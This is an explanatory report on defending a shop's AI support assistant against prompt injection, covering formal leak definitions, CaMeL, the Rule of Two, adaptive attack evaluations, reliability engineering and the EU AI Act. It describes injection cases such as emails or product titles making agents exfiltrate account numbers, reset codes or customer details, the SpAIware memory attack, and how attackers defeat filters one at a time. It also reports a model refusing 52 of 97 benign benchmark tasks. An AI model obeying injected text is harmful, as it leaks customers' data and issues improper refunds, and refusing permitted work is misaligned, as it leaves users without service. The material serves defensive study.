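Even well-trained models follow some hostile prompts, so the shop also needs to know how much damage a successful one can do. In the worst case, an attacker chooses every token the assistant's model generates. The model can still only write requests, and a runtime monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, can allow or deny each one. The monitor can check simple facts about a request, such as an amount, so the impossibility theorems about filters do not apply to it.

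Security engineers have two established ways to write a monitor's rules. Access control sets which actions a program may take, such as refunding an order. Information-flow control sets where data may go after a program has read it, such as whether a customer's address may reach an outside seller.

### Defining a leak

Noninterference, defined in 1982, is the strictest standard for information flow. It requires that whenever two runs of a system have the same attacker input and differ only in their secret data, the attacker sees the same thing in both. Dongol (2026) observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a useful agent often has to break this rule. For example, an assistant discloses private data whenever it answers a meeting request with its owner's availability.

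Declassification allows exceptions through a policy that lists what the system may release. Someone has to write this policy for each task, and it does not distinguish the extra information released because of an injection from what the task would disclose anyway.

Dongol's own definition, relative security, needs no written policy. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let r₁ and r₂ be two runs of an agent with secrets σ₁ and σ₂. The agent leaks the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ if

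Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

where Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting with the same data in memory, also leaks every difference that the real agent leaks. The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different text to get that result.

This freedom weakens the definition. Suppose the support assistant is meant only to confirm whether a postcode matches the one on an account. If an injection makes it send the full postcode, the attacker learns in one email what would otherwise take many guesses. The assistant still counts as relatively secure, because anyone could already tell two possible postcodes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rules this out by requiring the text sent to the reference agent to be independent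 of the secrets.

### Dongol's test cases

The test cases are all plan-then-execute agents. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted text, and the model then carries out steps such as summarising an email.

In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number attached, and the model follows it, so the number reaches the attacker's server. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the injection caused the leak. Fenced Summariser adds a fence, a rule that makes the monitor withdraw the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still makes the request, but the monitor denies it.

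In Meeting Reply, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an order to send the calendar but does not ask for a meeting. The agent sends it, which Alice did not authorise, but the attacker could have obtained it by asking for a meeting. The agent is therefore relatively secure against this injection. In Reset Code, the same agent also holds a password reset code, and the attacker orders it to include the code. No email would make the reference agent do that, so this is a new leak.

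Three cases concern the timing of a fence. The plan contains a lock command that disables sending for the rest of the run:

- Late Fence reads the email, then a secret, then locks. An injected message can carry the secret out just before the lock.
- Middle Fence reads the email, locks, then reads the secret. The secret is safe, but an injected message can still carry out any private data that was in memory from the start.
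- Early Fence locks before it reads the email, which leaves no opening.

The last two cases concern approval. In Tool Approval, Alice approves a reply and the monitor then permits the next message, whatever it says. An injected message containing private data can go out first and use up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted. In Call Approval, the monitor permits only the exact reply she approved, so an injected message can go out only if it is identical. If the reply arrives one step early, however, an attacker who can measure timing learns that the private data matched the approved text.

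The relative-security verdicts below are Dongol's, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Agent | Noninterference | Declassification, with a policy for the task | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fenced Summariser | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Meeting Reply | Fails | Holds if the policy releases the calendar | Holds for the injection described |
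| Reset Code | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Late Fence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early Fence | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tool Approval | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Call Approval | Fails, because the approved reply is itself private | Holds unless the attacker can measure timing | Holds unless the attacker can measure timing |

### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, under these conditions:

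- The monitor revokes a set of tools at the first untrusted read and never restores any of them.
- Each injected instruction makes the model issue a single call, to one of the revoked tools.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may obey any text it has read and put any secret into the call, but the moment at which it obeys cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the permitted calls that reach them, but not their timing, and sees no sign of a denied call.
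- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also be unable to go on obeying forever.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and nothing else changes, so the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents act identically and get the same answer from the monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. The same argument proves the uniform version, so a fenced agent avoids the postcode problem. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude, and Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked all of them.

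Each condition excludes a real kind of attack. In a case called Poisoned Variable, the agent plans to send the attacker's own email back to them, and the fence covers only the fetching tool. The injected instruction is a small program that makes no calls but overwrites the stored email with a secret, which the agent then sends as planned. Running injected code on a separate copy of the memory prevents this.

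In another case, Stale Loop, the agent handles one email after another and regains its sending tool each time, while the earlier email is still in its context. The model can then obey the old email with the restored tool. The remedy is to restore tools only when the context is empty, as it is at the start of each of the shop's cases. Stored notes would defeat this remedy by carrying instructions into the new context. In a reported attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page planted an instruction in the product's long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages.

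The theorem also assumes that every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and that outsiders cannot write to the sources it treats as trusted. Dongol notes that a calendar open to outside invitations violates the second assumption. The shop's order record does too, because it contains product titles from outside sellers.

A monitor that denied every call would satisfy relative security, so an operator has to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

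Dongol leaves several kinds of problem out of scope, and two of them matter to the shop. The first is any agent whose model chooses every call, like the shop's assistant. Such an agent has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The second is a harmful action that leaks nothing. An improper refund reveals no secret, so an assistant could be relatively secure and still issue improper refunds of £100 each.

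### Plan-then-execute, two models and CaMeL

Control-flow integrity is the guarantee suited to preventing harmful actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as confining all tool calls to a plan made only from trusted information. An email containing injected instructions cannot add a payment to a plan that has none. But if the plan allows for either a refund or a refusal, the email may influence which one happens, which is called branch steering.

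A plan-then-execute agent has this guarantee only if the model that reads untrusted text cannot call tools. In Willison's dual-model pattern, from April 2023, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the answers along without showing them to the privileged model, so an injection can falsify an answer but cannot request an action.

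A false answer can still leak data. In Dongol's example, an agent has the quarantined model draft a reply from the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The email contains an instruction to quote the notes, so the model includes them in the draft, which the agent sends as planned.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds information-flow control to the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags. For instance, a customer's address could carry a tag that allows only the customer and the shop's staff to receive it.

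Dongol's tests show two limits of such tags. If the quarantined model drafts a reply from private notes, the reply inherits the "private" tag, and the monitor blocks it even when it is honest and harmless. Tags can also miss information revealed by which branch the plan takes. Suppose the plan sends "1" if the quarantined model answers yes and "0" otherwise. Neither digit is private, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, which reveals one fact about them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

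The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database never reached the first two agents' planners. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

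The shop would create the same weakness if its assistant wrote free-text requests to a separate payment agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix it by splitting each request into a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

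- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The rule aims to prevent hostile text from making an agent read private data and send it out. An email agent could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose outside communication when it gains access to internal systems. This sequence is safe only if the agent starts with no sensitive data. Dongol's Middle Fence, which is similar, leaked data held in memory from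 the start.

The Rule of Two, unlike the fence theorem, has no proof, and its categories are broad. For example, an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can communicate externally (C) could still send spam, even without access to private data. Meta acknowledges that spam, excessive privileges and false statements in replies need other safeguards, and that people may confirm a warning without reading it.

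### What the restrictions cost

An agent that fixes its plan before reading anything cannot respond to surprises. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected file can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. This limitation caused most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined. In others, a tool returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued because the privileged model that wrote it never received the result.

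They measured how CaMeL affected task completion on two benchmarks that divide tasks among several agents. MultiAgentDojo adapts AgentDojo, and AssetOpsBench covers industrial equipment maintenance. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with the multi-agent version that closes the gap between agents.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
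|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 / 84.4 / 84.4 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 |

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores leave out 52 of the 97 tasks, which it refused even though they contained no attack. With those included, its scores are 69.1, 53.6 and 52.6. Most of the scores have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, so small differences mean little. The stronger models generally lost less, perhaps because they write programs that anticipate more of what could happen.

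In tests on MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across the five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the multi-agent version. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. An operator using GPT-5.5 would have given up 13 to 21 points of usefulness for protection against attacks that nobody had tried yet, a benefit this test could not detect.

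### Adaptive tests of defences outside the model

Until 2026, researchers had tested most of these defences only against fixed attacks, a practice that had made many trained defences and detectors look stronger than they were. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) reports an adaptive test of Progent, a monitor that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can extend them during a task, so the researchers wrote an injection meant to persuade this model to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a necessary step that had already been authorised.

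One evaluation of Progent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a selection of AgentDojo tasks and averaged three runs. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under fixed attacks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The result is encouraging but weak. The polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate could reflect a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one attack template and did not test attacks that use only permitted tools. They also work for a company that builds security products on the same principle.

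*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, seeing only how often earlier versions had worked. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 7.7% with Progent, and 28.0% with PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

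Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. Some requests specify the action and all its details, some leave details such as an amount to a document, and some leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 87.5% of the tasks that left the action open, and on 63.9% and 43.3% of the other two kinds. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for all three, partly because it often allowed only reading tools when the request named no action. That restriction also prevents the agent from carrying out the tasks on the to-do list.

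Both tests used weaker attackers than the shop's threat model assumes. Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence was in place, and Narisetty and colleagues' attacker knew but used only one handwritten template. Neither study tested an attacker with both full knowledge of the defence and hundreds of optimised attempts.

A monitor's resistance also depends on how it makes decisions. *AgentVisor* judges whether each call fits the user's goal and whether an attacker has swapped the recipient, using the request and a cleaned-up history. It never receives the untrusted text. The reported attack success rate is 0.65%, but the tests used only handwritten attacks, and judging meaning leaves more room for error than applying a fixed rule about recipients.

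The results for CaMeL and Progent come from benchmarks, not from products in daily use. Companies that sell agents publish related advice, such as the warning in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Such advice does not show which design a company's own products use.

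### A support assistant that has to reply

The shop cannot block its assistant's access to the sending tool after it reads an email, because the assistant has to reply. The assistant has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, since it reads strangers' emails, can access order records, and sends messages and refunds. Having staff approve every action would satisfy the rule but remove most of the reason for having an assistant. The shop can instead restrict what each tool accepts.

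Limiting who the assistant can email protects customers' data. The mail software sends replies only to the address on the customer's account, whatever address the model supplies. An outside seller then can't use a product title to make the assistant email them a customer's details. If a stranger forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer. The lookup tool must also return only that customer's own orders, or a dishonest customer could ask about someone else's.

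A message to the right person can still leak data. As in SpAIware, an injected title could make the assistant include an image whose web address contains the customer's details. When the customer's mail program loaded the image, it would send those details to the seller. Replies therefore have to be plain text, with links only to the shop's own pages. Less obvious channels may remain. For example, if the shop notifies sellers of refunds on their goods, an injection could reveal one fact about a customer by making a refund depend on that fact.

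Refund checks limit financial losses by preventing duplicate refunds, inflated amounts and payments to a stranger's account. A forged approval in a delivery note, as in agent data injection, has no effect on payment software that never reads the note. But a customer who lies about cracked kettles can still take up to £4,000 before each Friday audit.

A hostile seller could cause a larger loss without gaining anything. The seller's titles appear in 1,000 enquiries a month, or about 230 a week. If each led to an undeserved £100 refund for an honest customer, the shop would lose about £23,000 before the audit. A weekly cap of £5,000 on all automatic refunds would limit the loss, but the seller could use up the cap and delay refunds for everyone else. Dongol found the same problem with budgets, which control how many calls an agent makes but not which ones. Once the shop reaches the cap, further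 requests should go to staff instead of being refused.

These exceptions and refunds above £100 require exact-argument approval. A member of staff approves a particular order, amount and account, and the payment software accepts nothing else. A steered model therefore cannot use approval for a £120 refund to issue one for £500 or to refund another order. The approval screen must show the shop's own records because the assistant's summary may be false. Staff can still believe a customer's lie or approve a request without reading it.

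These limits give the shop an action clause to add to its requirement. Whatever text the model generates:

1. The mail software sends plain-text replies only to the address on the customer's account, with links only to the shop's own pages.
2. The lookup tool returns only that customer's orders.
3. The payment software refunds an order once, to the original payment method, for no more than the price paid or £100, and at most once a week per account.
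4. Automatic refunds stop at £5,000 a week across all accounts.
5. Any other refund needs a member of staff to approve the exact order, amount and account.

Passing this clause requires zero violations. A tester can replace the model with a simple program that sends every kind of forbidden request directly to the tools, so there is no need to find a successful prompt. The result stays valid when the shop changes its model, as long as the tools and their checks stay the same.

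The clause does not stop a steered model from giving false answers. Suppose the shop writes a fixed plan in which a quarantined model classifies each email, and the software then refunds, refuses or asks for more details. An email can still steer the model into answering "damaged", and the software will then issue a refund within the limits. The quarantined model should receive only the email, because its answer cannot reveal an address it was never given.

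Free-text replies create a different risk. An injected product title could make the assistant tell an honest customer that, to claim a refund, they must phone the seller and read out their card number. The reply would go to the right address, contain no forbidden link and disclose nothing, yet the customer might then give the seller the number. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text.

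The shop could limit this too by having the model choose among, say, 40 standard replies, with software filling in the dates and amounts. A fully steered model could then send the wrong reply but could not invent a phone number. The assistant would also be unable to answer questions that none of the replies cover.

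## How hostile prompts fit into reliability engineering

The shop's attack tests and action limits deal with people trying to make its assistant fail. The assistant can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it, such as misreading the date on a customer's order. Reliability engineers have long experience with such faults, and their methods work best when nobody is causing the faults on purpose.

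### What a reliability claim contains

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define reliability as how dependably a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated operating conditions. In their account, a claim of reliability needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure covers bad outcomes and unacceptable ways of reaching good ones. The assistant fails if it pays a correct refund but reads another customer's order on the way. Passing an uncertain case to a person counts as a success. The shop would have to limit how often that happens, or an assistant that passed every email to a person would look perfectly reliable.

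The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that a reliability claim covers. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in it. The shop could exclude those and claim reliability only for emails from honest customers, but it cannot keep other emails out.

Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it applies only to the exact configuration tested. Average benchmark accuracy is not enough, because it covers no stated period of use and weights every mistake equally.

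### From failure analysis to repair

Engineers begin with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of a system, they list how it could fail, what would cause the failure, and how to detect, prevent or contain it. Pan and colleagues extend this method to AI systems at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and human oversight. They include injected instructions among the causes of failure.

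The interfaces between parts need as much attention as the parts. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed. Part of an analysis for the shop might look like this:

| Failure | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund outside the policy | The model misreads a date | A customer's email contains a false approval | Staff overturn it in the Friday audit | Checks in the payment software |
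| Reply reveals another customer's data | The lookup tool returns the wrong record | An instruction in a product title | A name in the reply doesn't match the account | Limits on lookups and recipients |
| False advice about returns | An outdated help article | A planted customer review | Complaints; no article supports the advice | Search only articles written by staff |
| Valid claim refused | Unusual wording | A title that tells the model to refuse claims | The customer appeals to staff | A route to a person |

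Each failure has both kinds of cause, and the same control often helps with both. The causes differ in how easily an engineer can estimate their frequency. The shop can count misread dates, but it has no comparable way to predict how many sellers will plant instructions next year.

The next step is stress testing, which exposes failures so rare that ordinary testing would take years to produce them. Hardware engineers do this by running components hot or under heavy load. Pan and colleagues describe three equivalents for AI. A tester can run many more tasks than in normal use, make the inputs harder, or make the system's environment worse. For the shop, that could mean thousands of simulated emails a day, emails with contradictory dates or injected instructions, and an order database that stops responding halfway through a case.

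Once a system is in use, engineers monitor failures together with exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, because a list of incidents alone can show what goes wrong but not how often. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove so much further that their rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox's.

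A trend in failures can mislead even when it accounts for exposure, such as miles driven. The simplest model treats failures as independent events that occur at a predictable rate, but Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as this model allows. After correcting for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's slight improvement from zero, whereas Cruise's failures per mile fell by about 7% a month.

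Engineers then report, analyze and correct each failure in a repeating loop, and check whether the failure rate falls. For a language model, a repair may be further training, a new system prompt or a stricter runtime monitor. A repair can break something that used to work, so Pan and colleagues treat each repaired system as a new version that needs its own tests.

### How consistently current models perform

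Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, set out twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
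- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks the rules for a task and how serious the violations are.

Their consistency metric can distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task, and the metric is the average score over all tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds in four out of five runs on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on eight of the tasks and always fails on the other two. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first scores 0.36 and the second scores 1.

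The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well. Many were still sensitive to paraphrase, though the latest were modestly less so. In customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, which is a risk for a shop whose assistant issues refunds.

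The customer-service benchmark is small, and the team tested only one agent program on each benchmark. Their robustness metric can also miss some sensitivity to wording, because it divides average accuracy on reworded tasks by average accuracy on the originals. For example, an agent that solved eight of ten tasks, then a different eight after rewording, would get a perfect score.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar gap on much easier material. They gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

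Some drop is unavoidable, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The scores do show that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

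Neither study measures security. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks and limit their work to natural variation and incidental faults, and Kelly and colleagues used questions not adapted to any particular model. Consistency can also help an attacker. If an agent always fails on the same two tasks, honest users can learn to avoid them, but a dishonest customer who discovers that a certain kind of claim always gets an improper refund can exploit it every week.

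### Faults that somebody chooses

Suppose one request in 100 million triggers a fault. In a large service that receives a million requests a day, the fault would occur about once in 100 days if no one were trying to cause it, and an engineer might reasonably leave it alone. At a shop that receives 2,000 emails a week, honest customers would trigger such a fault about once in 960 years. But someone who knows the trigger can cause the fault with every message they send.

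A formula shows what has changed. Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate is

Σₓ P(x) f(x),

summed over all inputs. Random testing estimates this sum for ordinary traffic. An attacker leaves every f(x) as it was but replaces P with a distribution of their own, concentrated on the inputs where f(x) is high. The failure rate can then be as high as the largest f(x) that the attacker is able to find.

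Testers who see no failures in 3,000 random trials often report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Like GenCtrl's guarantee, this bound applies only to the distribution they sampled, and it places no limit on f(x) for any particular input.

Layers of protection help less when they fail on the same inputs. Three filters that each miss 1% of hostile emails will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent. If all three miss the same emails, they will together miss 1%, the same as one filter. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

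Filters that fail independently on ordinary attacks are not enough when an attacker can experiment. Suppose the shop's error messages reveal which filter stopped an email, and the attacker can change the feature that filter checks without affecting the others. The attacker can then work on one filter at a time, at about 100 tries each, and get past all three in about 300 tries instead of a million. The shop should therefore not reveal which filter blocked a message, and it should test the three together against someone trying to beat them all.

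Using different kinds of model helps. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied attacks on models that judge other models' answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma model alone and 19.3% of the time against a voting committee of seven different models. A classical theorem guarantees that such a vote becomes more accurate as members are added, if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Maloyan notes that this result about accuracy does not by itself establish robustness. The 19.3% rate is also far higher than multiplying small, independent error rates would suggest.

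A repair can also make a system much more reliable in ordinary use while hardly improving its security. Suppose ten phrases can each make a shop's model issue an improper refund, and one of them accounts for 90% of the cases in ordinary email. Fixing the model's response to that phrase cuts the ordinary failure rate by 90%, but a dishonest customer can still use any of the other nine.

For the same reason, records of past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Pan and colleagues propose applying their failure-rate models to agents' unsafe tool calls once companies keep suitable logs. That should work for calls caused by ordinary mistakes, but the rate for calls caused by attacks would describe only the people who have attacked so far, and it could jump the day somebody publishes a working prompt.

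Chance still matters in some attacks, such as a hostile product title that works in only some enquiries. Probability is the right tool for estimating how often such a title will succeed, as long as the tester uses titles as good as an attacker could write.

### One discipline or two

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats security as part of a larger subject, dependability, which is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The attributes of dependability include reliability (continuity of correct service), availability, safety and integrity. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability for authorised users.

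In one vocabulary used in reliability engineering, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system's service deviates from what it should be. Malicious acts are one class of fault. They usually succeed only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows an external fault to do harm. An internal fault can lie dormant until some input activates it.

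This vocabulary fits prompt injection closely. The model's tendency to obey instructions in a product title is an internal fault that its developers did not intend. The seller's title is a malicious external fault that activates it. The resulting error is a request to send out a customer's address, and a failure occurs only if the mail software sends the address. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to radiation that gets into a circuit because the circuit lacks shielding. In both cases, the designer can remove the weakness or stop the error from spreading.

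They also require a system's specification to name the classes of fault it must withstand and the environment in which people will use it. Omitting a class of fault that will occur is itself a fault in the specification. By this standard, if a shop specifies its assistant only for honest emails, the specification is faulty even before the assistant is built.

The case for a separate discipline is that failures caused by an attacker are harder to predict from measurements. An engineer can measure how much radiation reaches a circuit and predict the failures, but an attacker studies the circuit for its weakest point and reacts to whatever protection the engineer adds. Security testers therefore assume that the opponent knows the design, and they count a weakness as serious even if nobody has ever triggered it. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They describe dependability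 and security as having followed "distinct, but convergent paths", report no consensus on how to measure them, and list unified measures as future work.

The unified view is more convincing about specifications, because a customer whose address leaks suffers the same harm whether a software bug or a hostile product title caused the leak. The shop therefore needs a single list of failures that includes both. But the separate view is more convincing about evidence, because ordinary use, however extensive, can't replace an attempt to break the system. The shop can cover both kinds of failure in one requirement as long as it keeps the results of ordinary and adversarial tests separate instead of averaging them into a single score.

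### What each side can borrow

Like reliability engineers, security testers can define failures before testing, run the same attack several times, record the number of attempts as exposure, and tie every result to a version of the system. Severity matters too. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues score safety in a similar way, but they keep it out of their overall reliability score so that a rare disaster is not averaged away. For attacks, the probability is meaningful only for a stated attacker.

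Adversarial tests can also reveal ordinary faults. The chatbot that answered as a gerbil had followed a sample command in its own documentation, and nobody had attacked it. An injection test would probably have revealed the weakness before a user did. Contradictory records and text that looks like an approval also occur by accident, as when a customer forwards an old email in which staff approved a different refund.

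A successful attack is poor evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter the fault. Engineers who test a component at high temperature can often use a physical model of wear to estimate its lifetime at normal temperature. Nobody has an equivalent way to convert the results of attacks on a language model into failure rates in ordinary use. Some attacks found by search are gibberish that no honest customer will type, while a plain sentence that causes a failure may come up every week.

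In one such stress test, which Pan and colleagues summarise, Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with distortions of set strengths, retrained it and counted its errors over time. Accuracy could fall and then recover as the classifier adapted. The result describes the classifier's resistance to those families of attack at those strengths, and the test would need repeating for any others.

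Ordinary tests, in turn, provide some information about security. If rewording a request often changes the assistant's decision, a dishonest customer can easily get a different answer by rewording theirs. Maloyan proves that for attacks that make only small changes to an input, a system's vulnerability is limited by how often small changes alter its decision. The proof does not extend to larger changes, such as adding a paragraph of instructions, so an assistant could handle every paraphrase correctly and still obey an injected command.

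Because defences against injection can make an agent less useful, the shop needs to run its ordinary tests again after every security repair.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

European law also separates accidental faults from attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must address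 inputs designed to make a model err.

The distinction affects the recruiter's system that scores CVs, since the Act counts AI that screens job applicants as high-risk. If an unusual page layout makes the system misread an honest applicant's CV, the problem falls most naturally under paragraph 4. If an applicant hides an instruction to approve the CV, paragraph 5 seems to apply, because the instruction is an input designed to cause a mistake, though the article does not mention prompt injection. It is less clear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a legitimate user who writes a jailbreak.

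Redundancy, such as backup systems, can make a system more robust (paragraph 4). It works well against a server failure, but running two copies of the same model is little help against a prompt injection that works on both.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, and they identify legal and technical difficulties in applying the Act's provisions on them. One difficulty is clear from the text of Article 15, which sets no numerical threshold or attacker budget and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

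Article 15 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). An assistant that answers emails about kettles is unlikely to be in either group, so the shop has to set its own standard.

### The requirement for the support assistant

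The shop can now combine its ordinary tests, its attacker budget and its action limits:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer customers' emails about their orders, and request the refunds that the returns policy allows |
| Critical failures | Any action outside the limits; one customer's data reaching anyone else |
| Major failures | A refund that the policy forbids; false advice that could cost a customer money |
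| Minor failures | A valid claim refused, or passed to staff without need |
| Operating envelope | Up to 2,000 emails a week, in English, from anyone; named versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools; hostile text in emails, delivery notes and product titles |
| Outside the envelope | Dishonest staff, stolen passwords and a backdoor planted by the model's supplier |
| Ordinary use | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of emails lead to a refund that the policy forbids; of 100 cases run five times each with varied wording, at least 90 are right every time |
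| Dishonest customer | With 200 emails per scenario and £5,000, breaches at most 2 of 100 scenarios |
| Outside seller | With 20 titles per scenario, each read in 50 enquiries, and £5,000, breaches no scenario |
| Usefulness under attack | At least 95 of 100 honest cases handled correctly |
| Action limits | No violations when a test program sends forbidden requests directly to the tools |

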